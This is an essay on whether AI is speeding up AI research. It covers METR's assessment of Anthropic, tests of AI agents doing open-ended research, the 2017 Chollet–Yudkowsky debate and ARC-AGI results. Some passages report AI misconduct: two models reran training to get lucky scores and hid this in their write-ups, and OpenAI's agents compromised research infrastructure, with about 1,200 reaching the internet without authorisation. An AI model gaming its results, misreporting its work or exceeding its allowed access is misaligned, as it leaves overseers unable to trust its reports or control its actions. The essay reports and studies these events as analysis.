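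The rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Since a new model needs all these kinds of work, the one with the lowest rate can delay the others.

Anthropic makes this point about itself, using Amdahl's law. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck. The company has responded with an automated reviewer. By Anthropic's own analysis, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot site.

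Anthropic also argues that research would keep speeding up even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because choosing them is only a "single-digit fraction" of the work. If that fraction is 5 percent and AI did everything else instantly, research would go twenty times as fast. But the other 95 percent includes experiments, which take computing time no matter how good the researcher is.

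### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Both companies benefit if people believe their research is speeding up, so an outside check is valuable. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

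The main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

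METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI would have added 80 percent of the old pace and everything else 20 percent. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the speedup.

That still leaves the computing that researchers use to test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to buy them more of it. One model of the relationship, which Tadepalli takes from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

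software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45,

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If labour and computing both double, so does progress. If only labour doubles, progress rises by 46 percent, and labour would have to grow about 3.5-fold to double progress by itself. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is under half.

The disagreement is partly about whether to credit AI with the extra computing, which one could do if AI was the reason for buying it. When assessing the claim that AI self-improvement is limited, it is better to count the computing separately, because the models did not make the chips.

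In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent a further speedup over the next year. However, Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't check the part of the assessment most relevant to the claim that situated and culturally embedded intelligence limits self-improving AI.

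A doubled pace is roughly what Christiano expected to see on the way to an intelligence explosion, but a very good new tool whose benefits soon level off would produce it too. The two cases will visibly differ only in whether the next doubling comes sooner. The benchmarks also consist largely of tasks with clear answers, on which models had already improved fastest.

### Two tests of original research

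*Shadow evaluations* test AI agents on work without clear answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect a change in the kind of data a model receives. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, additional money for chips, and access to the web. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference.

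Both were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, repairing faulty rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled the human authors' early ones, but they gave up on those ideas after small tests with artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

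Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. Some of the researchers had also publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, which they disclosed. Still, the reviews leave little doubt that the papers were bad. When the researchers repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made most of the same mistakes.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that did have a score. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 tried to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

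Assessed generously, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. Adjusted for training time, the figure was 15 percent. Most of the method seemed to come from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical training until they got a better score by chance, and Fable 5's working described this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Their write-ups hid or played down the reruns.

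Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research, so the model's failure may be weaker evidence of what AI can do than it seems. The misleading write-ups are a more general problem. If people have to check every result, their time remains a bottleneck however many results the agents produce.

These failures are compatible with a real speedup at Anthropic. The company argues that AI rarely advances through great new ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at that kind of work. Kirgis and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much the development of leading models depends on open-ended research.

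### Closed loops and bought inputs

In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) thinks the failures come from the structure of the loop. Salvaggio compares a closed system that learns from only its own output to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces nothing but a howl. To keep improving, a system needs new signals about what counts as better, and variety among the things it tries. Agents with the same training offer little variety. Automatic checks provide such signals mainly in subjects such as code and mathematics, so progress there doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves.

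The experiments on groups of copied agents support Salvaggio's point about variety. The evidence supports the point about signals less than Salvaggio suggests. Salvaggio cites the shadow evaluations, but those agents were not in a closed loop. They could search the web, use real data and get outside reviews that identified what was wrong, but they did not make good use of these new signals.

Sebastian Benthall had earlier given a mathematical argument for why a system can't improve far by itself. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, starts from a formula by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence, *I*, grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by *recalcitrance*, the difficulty of improving it. If effort rises with intelligence and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. But if both rise in proportion to intelligence, the rate is

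d*I*/d*t* = (*aI* + *b*) / (*cI* + *d*),

which settles towards *a*/*c*. Suppose *a* is 2 and the other three constants are 1. The rate is 1.5 when *I* is 1, 1.91 when it is 10 and 1.99 when it is 100, and it never reaches 2. With the difficulty fixed at 1, the rate at an intelligence of 100 would be 201.

To find out which case applies, Benthall looks at prediction, an ability that nearly every kind of intelligent work needs. A system can predict better in four ways:

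1. It can calculate more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
2. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
3. It can start from better assumptions, but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence.
4. It can get better data, for which it has to interact with the world.

An AI system's gains from rewriting its own code eventually run out, and further improvement then requires more hardware and data. How hard these are to get depends on the system's environment as well as its intelligence.

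This is the clearest argument for treating hardware and data as context, and hardware plainly constrains AI companies today. Benthall shows that better code has a limit but not how near it is, and the 52-fold speedup suggests that some programs start far from it. The argument also doesn't show that hardware and data get harder to obtain as a system becomes more intelligent. Benthall says only what would follow if they did, and accepts that the case is not decisive. Since *I* has no unit, steady growth could also be very fast by human standards.

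Proponents of an intelligence explosion answer that AI is taking over the missing inputs one by one. Anthropic suggests that "research taste", the ability to choose good problems and recognise dead ends, may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining jokes. More than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that automated research could set off an intelligence explosion. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports one of the figures they cited, that the share of Anthropic's research and development done by AI with only light supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August.

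AI systems may be able to buy inputs they can't produce. Companies already buy chips, data and experts' time, and a system that earned money could pay for more. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. But buyers can't immediately get chips that no factory has the capacity to make. If several developers' systems all need more chips at once, the price will rise, much as Benthall supposed. Anthropic lists chip production and the electricity grid among the things that could stall progress.

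### Missing inputs and missing skills

A model may fail because it lacks outside input or because it lacks a skill. Researchers can tell which by supplying the missing input. If the same model then succeeds, it lacked only the input. If it still fails, and a later model succeeds with the same input, the earlier model lacked a skill.

By this test, the agents in the shadow evaluations mostly lacked skills. Both main agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so more money would probably not have helped. GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. More money might have helped it, but a good researcher would have made the budget last.

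Epoch AI also tested newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training, and gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these models matched the original score, so knowing the idea was not enough, and the models were also worse at carrying it out. Some of the remaining gap may still be due to missing context, because a published paper leaves out many small tricks that its authors know.

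Learning from practice is one skill that models lacked at first but later gained. Kirgis and colleagues cited evidence that leading models did not get better at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even when they could keep notes. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, improved substantially over ten games. Anyone who had taken the earlier failure as a permanent limit would have been proved wrong within months. Other gaps remain. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

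A more capable model still needs computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, progress falls to zero without it, however much labour there is. Better algorithms can get more out of each chip, which loosens the limit, but researchers also need chips to find those algorithms.

Automated research also depends on permission, another outside input, which OpenAI briefly withdrew in July 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused one stage of training for its latest models for two weeks. The computing used for this kind of training fell sharply, although the models were as capable as before. For now, a company can slow its models' research by cutting off their access to the infrastructure they use. This depends on the models staying where the company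 puts them, and Stan reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had reached the internet without authorisation in the incident that led to the pause.

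## The 2017 exchange between Chollet and Yudkowsky, and how it has aged

In 2017 AI did almost none of the work of AI research, so Chollet and Yudkowsky had to argue about self-improving machines mostly from general principles. In his essay, Chollet argued against an intelligence explosion with points about generality, bodies, culture and growth. In a reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky quoted passages from the essay and answered them one at a time. He was judging whether Chollet had given good reasons to rule out an explosion, not trying to prove that one would happen, so where he wins a point, an explosion remains possible but doesn't become likely.

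Chollet and Yudkowsky agreed on more than one might expect. Chollet objected to the idea of a "brain in jar" that could become more and more intelligent whatever its situation. Yudkowsky accepted the objection but knew of no major writer on the subject who held that idea. He also thought it mattered little whether a powerful system was one agent or a hundred, as long as it pursued its goals coherently. They mainly disagreed about whether intelligence's dependence on situation and culture limits self-improving AI.

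### Generality and coin flips

Chollet's most sweeping argument is that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus, and a human's for being human. In support, he cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which holds that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems.

Three coin flips are enough to show how the theorem works. They can produce eight sequences. If all eight are equally likely, the first two flips don't help anyone predict the third. After two heads, for example, heads and tails are still equally likely, so every rule for predicting the third flip is right half the time.

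Yudkowsky replied that we don't live in a world where every sequence is equally likely. Suppose instead that the coin may be biased, and that at the start every degree of bias is equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability that the next flip is heads is then

(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives heads a probability of one half before any flips, three quarters after two heads, and about two thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. A rule that always gives heads a 73 percent chance will do better on a coin with that bias, but Laplace's rule nearly catches up within a couple of hundred flips. Laplace's rule can also learn the bias of a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, which the fixed rule never will. On a fair coin, it does only slightly worse than a rule that always gives one half.

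Laplace's rule also fails on some sequences. If heads and tails alternate perfectly, it keeps predicting about 50 percent, while a person soon sees the pattern. People are therefore more general than Laplace's rule, which is more general than the fixed rule. Yudkowsky put *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method that no real computer could run, at the top of this ordering. It considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones.

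Yudkowsky is right about the no free lunch theorem. It treats a world without any regularities as being as likely as ours, and nobody needs a machine to work in such a world. Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the theorem trivial and wrote that using it to draw conclusions about AI "is not a promising sign". But Yudkowsky's ranking of rules for predicting coin flips doesn't measure how hard it is to get from one rule to a better one. Someone had to notice alternating patterns before anyone could write a better rule than Laplace's, and the coin example doesn't show whether a machine would find the next such improvement in a day or a century.

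### One scale or many

People continued to argue about whether it makes sense to call one mind more intelligent than another. Scott Alexander defended the idea in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) by comparing intelligence to strength. People who say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than someone's grandmother mean that he would win at boxing, wrestling and lifting weights, abilities that usually go together. They don't have to believe in a pure essence of strength. The word is still useful even if it is impossible to decide whether Tyson is stronger than the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger.

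Alexander argued that "intelligence" works the same way. People's verbal and math SAT scores correlate at 0.72, almost as strongly as the grip strength of their two hands, at 0.76. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-2 on both halves of the test.

Alexander argued that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, not that one will happen. He imagined a box of steroids with a very tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can become stronger still. Similarly, people became intelligent enough to invent writing, which made them more capable. But the strength explosion ends once the box is empty. For it to continue, each dose would have to make someone strong enough to open another box with about as much in it. McDermott had doubted that gains in intelligence would sustain themselves this way, objecting that they might dwindle.

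In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against ranking minds on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Because there are a huge number of possible goals and environments, and no correct way to weight them, one scoring method might give a system an intelligence of 3.56 while another, equally reasonable method gives a very different number. They point out that if there is no single scale, intelligence is not the quantity that grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion.

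Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be a "strange intelligence" that outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that people find easy, sometimes within the same subject. For example, a change to a picture too small for people to notice can make an image classifier give it an absurd label. They don't think such mistakes show that a system lacks intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. They are equally wary of treating a high IQ score as proof that an AI has broad abilities.

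This is a good argument against Chalmers's sequence of AI, AI+ and AI++. It is a weaker argument against an intelligence explosion, because a system doesn't need an overall score to improve its successor. It has to be good at particular jobs, such as writing training code and designing experiments, which researchers can measure separately. If a new system is better than the old one at all of these jobs, it scores higher however they are weighted.

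Strange intelligence makes bottlenecks more likely, because if the new system is much better at some jobs and no better at others, the jobs where it hasn't improved will slow down the rest. OpenAI's research agents are already uneven in this way. Alexander's correlations can't rule out such bottlenecks, since people's abilities may be correlated for reasons, such as health and schooling, that have no equivalent in machines.

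### A human brain in an octopus

Chollet asked what would happen if someone put a newly created human brain in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea. It might never learn to control eight arms, and it might not even survive more than a few days. Human brains come with built-in expectations of hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He inferred that intelligence is tied to a particular body and can't grow far without changes to that body and its surroundings.

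The comparison is a little unfair, because a newborn baby left alone would not survive more than a few days in its own body either. Yudkowsky answered that built-in expectations might work in either of two ways. The part of the brain that controls movement could be like the rule that always predicts 73 percent, and never learn to use another body. Or it could be like a Laplace learner that starts as if it had already seen 72 heads and 26 tails, which also begins at 73 percent but can change its estimate. If the coin lands heads 7 percent of the time, the learner's estimate falls to about 13 percent after a thousand flips, compared with 7 percent for a learner without the misleading start. Built-in knowledge of the wrong body can thus slow learning without preventing it.

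Yudkowsky didn't think it mattered much which description was right. People given a console and an octopus-like robot could learn to control it by deliberate practice, as they learn to drive cars and fly aircraft. They could also train a neural network to move the arms, perhaps with Chollet's own Keras library. Training a network would be closest to what a seed AI would do, and it shows how a general problem-solver can work around a specialised part of itself.

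Chollet also cited so-called feral children, though their histories are very poor evidence. Yudkowsky argued that children might need culture even if minds in general do not, because evolved traits tend to depend on whatever the environment always provides. The visual cortex, for example, needs light in childhood to develop properly, and nearly all our ancestors had light. If a tenth of them had grown up in darkness, Yudkowsky thought, we would probably have evolved brains that could develop without it. Children have also always grown up among other people, so they may have come to depend on that too. But engineers can build things that evolution did not, such as wheeled vehicles, so an AI might not have the same need.

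This is a good reason not to assume that machines need what children need, but it doesn't show that machines need less. Language models turned out not to need a body or a family, but they needed far more text than any person could read.

### The conveyor belt

In Chollet's best-known comparison, improving a brain on its own is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt. The factory will not produce more if the machines along the belt work no faster. He argued that a better mind likewise needs better senses, better tools and a richer environment.

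Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience to get from broad assumptions to a specific problem, but objected that it might need very little. He suggested that an AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days, the time AlphaGo Zero took to play the millions of games it needed. He compared treating the need for experience as a meaningful limit to concluding that a supernova is harmless because its heat is finite.

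The conveyor belt is also a weak argument for a simpler reason. Speeding up the belt achieves nothing only if something else is limiting the factory's output. If the belt is the slowest part, a faster one will raise output until the next slowest part becomes the limit. Chollet's argument therefore depends on his claim that brains have never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. The comparison can't support that claim, which requires evidence about what limits AI design in practice.

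Chollet also argued that billions of people working over thousands of years will eventually produce superhuman AI, but no individual could, so no individual AI will be able to build an AI greater than itself. Yudkowsky pointed out that this seems to rely on a general rule that if civilisation has put great effort into a problem, no single system can get much further on its own. That rule was already false by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. Anyone who thinks it holds for AI design needs to explain how AI design differs from chess.

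Part of the explanation may be that results in AI research are often slower and harder to check than the outcome of a chess game. That makes slower progress plausible, but it is not a reason to expect no progress, since many steps are easy to check.

Chollet stated that any individual intelligence will always be limited by its context. Yudkowsky answered that this is also "True of mice", yet people are much more intelligent than mice. This is a fair test, since an argument proves too much if it would also have shown that humans could never surpass mice. But Vinding's point that culture can begin only once limits what we can conclude from the comparison, because the past leap doesn't guarantee another of the same size.

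### Researchers a thousand times faster

To test whether brains hold back AI design, Yudkowsky imagined running researchers' minds on computers at 1,000 times normal speed. They could use ordinary computers but not do new experiments in physics or biology. They would spend much of their time waiting for programs to finish, so progress might be only 50 times as fast. If today's researchers instead got computers 1,000 times as fast, progress might be at most 5 times as fast.

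Amdahl's law can turn these guesses into statements about the work. If speeding up one part 1,000 times speeds up the whole project *S* times, and everything else keeps its old pace, that part must take up a share

*p* = (1 − 1/*S*) / (1 − 1/1,000)

of the original time. For *S* = 50 the share is 98 percent, and for *S* = 5 it is 80 percent. So the first guess implies that nearly all AI research is thinking, and the second that most of it is waiting for computers.

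These shares add up to 178 percent, so they can't describe separate parts of the same schedule. Yudkowsky's guesses may still be reasonable, because the rest of the work would not keep its old pace. Researchers with plenty of time to think can design smaller experiments, as Yudkowsky expected the fast researchers to do, and those with plenty of computing can try a hundred ideas instead of working out which is best.

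Greenblatt's formula, which Tadepalli used to analyse Anthropic's progress, allows for this kind of substitution. If a thousandfold speedup counts as a thousandfold increase in labour, progress rises by a factor of 1,000^0.55, or about 45, which is close to Yudkowsky's 50. A thousandfold increase in computing gives 1,000^0.45, or about 22, much more than 5. Nobody has observed a change anywhere near this large, so the match with Yudkowsky's 50 may be luck.

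Chollet gave no number, but the table shows what his claim requires.

| Share of the work that is thinking | Progress with thinking 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 98% | 48 times |
| 99.9% | 500 times |

Thinking would be an insignificant bottleneck only if it made up about a tenth of the work, which is hard to believe of a field whose companies pay so much for researchers and for agents to help them. But near the bottom of the table, raising thinking's share of the work from 98 to 99.9 percent increases the speedup tenfold. Nobody can estimate the share that precisely, so we can't use this reasoning to tell a large speedup from an enormous one.

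Yudkowsky's first guess gives some support to both sides. Waiting for computers would waste 95 percent of the researchers' extra speed, so context would have a large effect. But they would still work at 50 times the normal pace and make ten years of progress in about ten weeks.

### Straight lines and exponential curves

Chollet also argued from history that when a process feeds on its own output, bottlenecks and counter-reactions soon make its growth linear or bring it to a plateau. His examples included robots that help to make better robots, empires that use their armies to gain more territory, and investors who reinvest their profits. His main example was science. He judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous fifty years, and that mathematics was moving little faster than in 1920.

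Yudkowsky answered that the world's economic output refutes the claim that no complex system grows exponentially. The economy had bottlenecks too, he argued, and people found ways round them. He is right, but economic growth is an awkward example for defending a single self-improving machine. At 3 percent a year, output takes more than 23 years to double, and that growth comes from the whole of civilisation. Chollet could accept the example and say that it describes the kind of system he had in mind.

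Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been roughly linear, and blamed human bureaucracy. Chollet attributed it to the growth of knowledge, which requires researchers to train longer and specialise more narrowly. His explanation seems more convincing, because bureaucracy alone doesn't explain why training takes longer. But it gives less reason to expect linear progress from machines, because, as Yudkowsky noted, every new person has to learn everything from the beginning, whereas engineers can copy what a program has learned.

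The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between theirs on the blog Windows on Theory. He agreed with Chollet that people who influenced history rarely did so by intelligence alone, and mentioned William James Sidis, a child prodigy who lived in obscurity as an adult. But he thought science was accelerating, because its results become tools for more science. For instance, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helped engineers build better computers.

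Barak thought that even a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it was large and fast enough. But Barak expected the acceleration to come from better tools instead, and saw no benefit in thinking of algorithms as a new species. Barak still sided with "the alarmists" about the danger of deploying technology whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

Part of this disagreement is about how to measure progress, since counting discoveries, citations or years of added life expectancy can produce different curves. In mathematics, though, the wave of AI proofs in 2026 broke the linear trend Chollet described.

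### How the predictions turned out

Chollet was largely right about where general AI would come from. He wrote that civilisation as a whole would create it, with more help from books, computers, mathematics and the internet than from any one brain. Language models fit that description well, and no small program has rewritten itself into a general intelligence. The models learned from the writing of millions of people, and thousands of engineers built them with equipment from all over the world.

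Yudkowsky had asked why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass human reasoning as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed human Go. Nobody has built one. Self-play from nothing still works mainly where a program can check its results, and general AI started from human text instead. Yudkowsky had also mentioned that route. When Chollet doubted that a superhuman AI could do more than a clever person, Yudkowsky asked, "It can't eat the Internet?" The original AlphaGo had learned from stored human games, and Yudkowsky saw no reason why engineers could not also compress general human abilities into a database to give an AI its start, which is close to what pretraining does.

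Chollet's doubt has aged badly. He correctly described the AI of 2017 as extremely specialised, but took this as evidence that all intelligence is specialised. Today's leading models translate, write software, prove theorems and give legal advice. They started with human knowledge and have passed human experts in some fields, most clearly in mathematics. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in pre-release testing, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

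In Chollet's defence, these models have been trained on far more text than a clever person has read, and many copies can work at once. That better context may explain much of their success. But this defence implies that engineers can give a machine a far richer context than any person has, so human surroundings do not set its limit.

Yudkowsky's boldest suggestion was that an AI able to design proteins could build its own biology, then machines that reproduce themselves, and so stop needing most of the human economy. AI has since largely solved the related problem of predicting proteins' shapes. Biologists found the predictions extremely useful but still needed laboratories, suppliers and trials. Running an independent industry takes far more than designing molecules, and nothing since 2017 shows that an AI able to do the second could quickly learn to do the first.

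Yudkowsky won most of the arguments about logic, but it is easier to find a gap in a proof of impossibility than to prove something impossible. Chollet better described how general AI would develop, although he expected far too little of it.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

Chollet later turned from whether intelligence could explode to how to measure it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he complained that AI researchers confused success at particular tasks with the flexibility to handle new ones, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe the distinction. Developers can make a system succeed at a task by giving it enough training data. Chollet proposed that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it had. According to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares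 skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

This definition brought Chollet closer to Yudkowsky's position. In 2017 Chollet had stressed that every mind needs experience, and Yudkowsky had replied that the important question is how much. Chollet's definition includes that amount in its measure of intelligence. Under this measure, a system that needs a tenth as much experience to learn the same skill is more intelligent, so dependence on context becomes a quantity that engineers can reduce.

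To measure this efficiency, Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require very little cultural knowledge. People scored above 95 percent, while GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 percent despite being far larger than earlier models. Chollet concluded that making models larger would not by itself make them flexible.

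A version of OpenAI's o3 matched people on the original puzzles in 2024 by doing much more work on each puzzle after seeing it. Chollet calls this approach *test-time adaptation* and regards it as a real advance. In 2025 he released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. The third set, ARC-AGI-3, followed in March 2026 and consists of simple games without instructions or a stated goal, so the player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win.

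| Test | Early results | Latest results |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1–2% (o3), then 24% in the 2025 competition | 91.25% in the 2026 competition |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.51% at launch | 81.2% with standard software, 100% with the developer's own |

The 24 percent figure comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), which describes a contest with 1,455 teams. The latest figures, released on December 4, are in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The 81.2 percent is Claude Fable 5.2's score, and the 100 percent is GPT-6.2 Astra's.

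Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was especially fast. In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 still scored below 1 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people new to the game, so it comes close to measuring learning efficiency. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The model wrote each game's rules as short logical statements, in a notation it made up, and used them to plan.

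These scores reflect the experience a model gets within a game, but not the enormous amount of text it learned from beforehand. By Chollet's 2019 definition, such a model may still be a much less efficient learner than a child. But not every result depends on that text. Faisal mentions a model trained from scratch that scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard with 76 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

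### The same model in different surroundings

ARC-AGI-3 also became an unplanned experiment on context. A model needs some software around it, known as a *harness*, to show it the game, pass on its moves and store what it wants to remember. The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses:

- GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. With a harness that also preserved its reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9 percent and cost less to run, as ARC Prize reports.
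- GPT-5.6's scores tripled when its developer turned on two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One retains the model's reasoning and the other condenses long histories.
- Claude Opus 5 went from 30 to 100 percent inside a larger agent system that NVIDIA (2026) built.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate harness, in which the model writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program's predictions against everything that has happened so far, and uses the program to plan its moves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99 percent on the public games with this harness and no changes to the models. At about the same time, the best result for a model with the standard harness was 7.78 percent, on a separate set of games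 that ARC Prize keeps partly private.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, scored 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with an open model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to run on a single graphics card. The agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, much as Otto used his notebook. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any one component.

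The results strongly support Chollet's dependence claim. A model that forgets its own reasoning after every move plays poorly, however well it reasons. The results support the limit claim much less, because the missing context was only software. Once engineers supplied it, models that had looked hopeless beat most people, so they had lacked the input rather than the skill to play well. Writing a harness is also programming, which AI now does well. However, few other kinds of context are as easy to supply. In a game, a player also learns at once whether a move worked, and mistakes do no damage.

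### What Chollet is building now

Chollet no longer seems to think machines will stay narrow. In 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had shortened his estimate of the time until human-level general AI from about ten years to about five. He has also founded a research company, Ndea, to build it.

According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks intelligence needs two kinds of abstraction. The first is noticing that things look alike, which neural networks are good at. The second is recognising that two things follow the same rules even when they look different, as a programmer does. Ndea's planned system would use a neural network to suggest promising pieces of a solution and a search program to assemble them. Without the suggestions, the search would have far too many combinations to try. The system would add each useful new piece it found to a shared library, making later problems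 easier.

A system like this would improve itself, though its library would grow only as it met new problems. That is consistent with Chollet's 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which rejected an explosion but not self-improvement. Still, Chollet is now trying to build a machine that gets better at solving problems by solving them, and he hopes it will speed up science. How much it could improve would depend partly on whether it could find worthwhile problems for itself.

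Chollet's tests have also moved towards this question. ARC Prize (2025) wrote that general AI still needed new ideas, though it praised systems that repeatedly revise their own answers. Its next test, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027. According to Faisal, its tasks will require systems to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.
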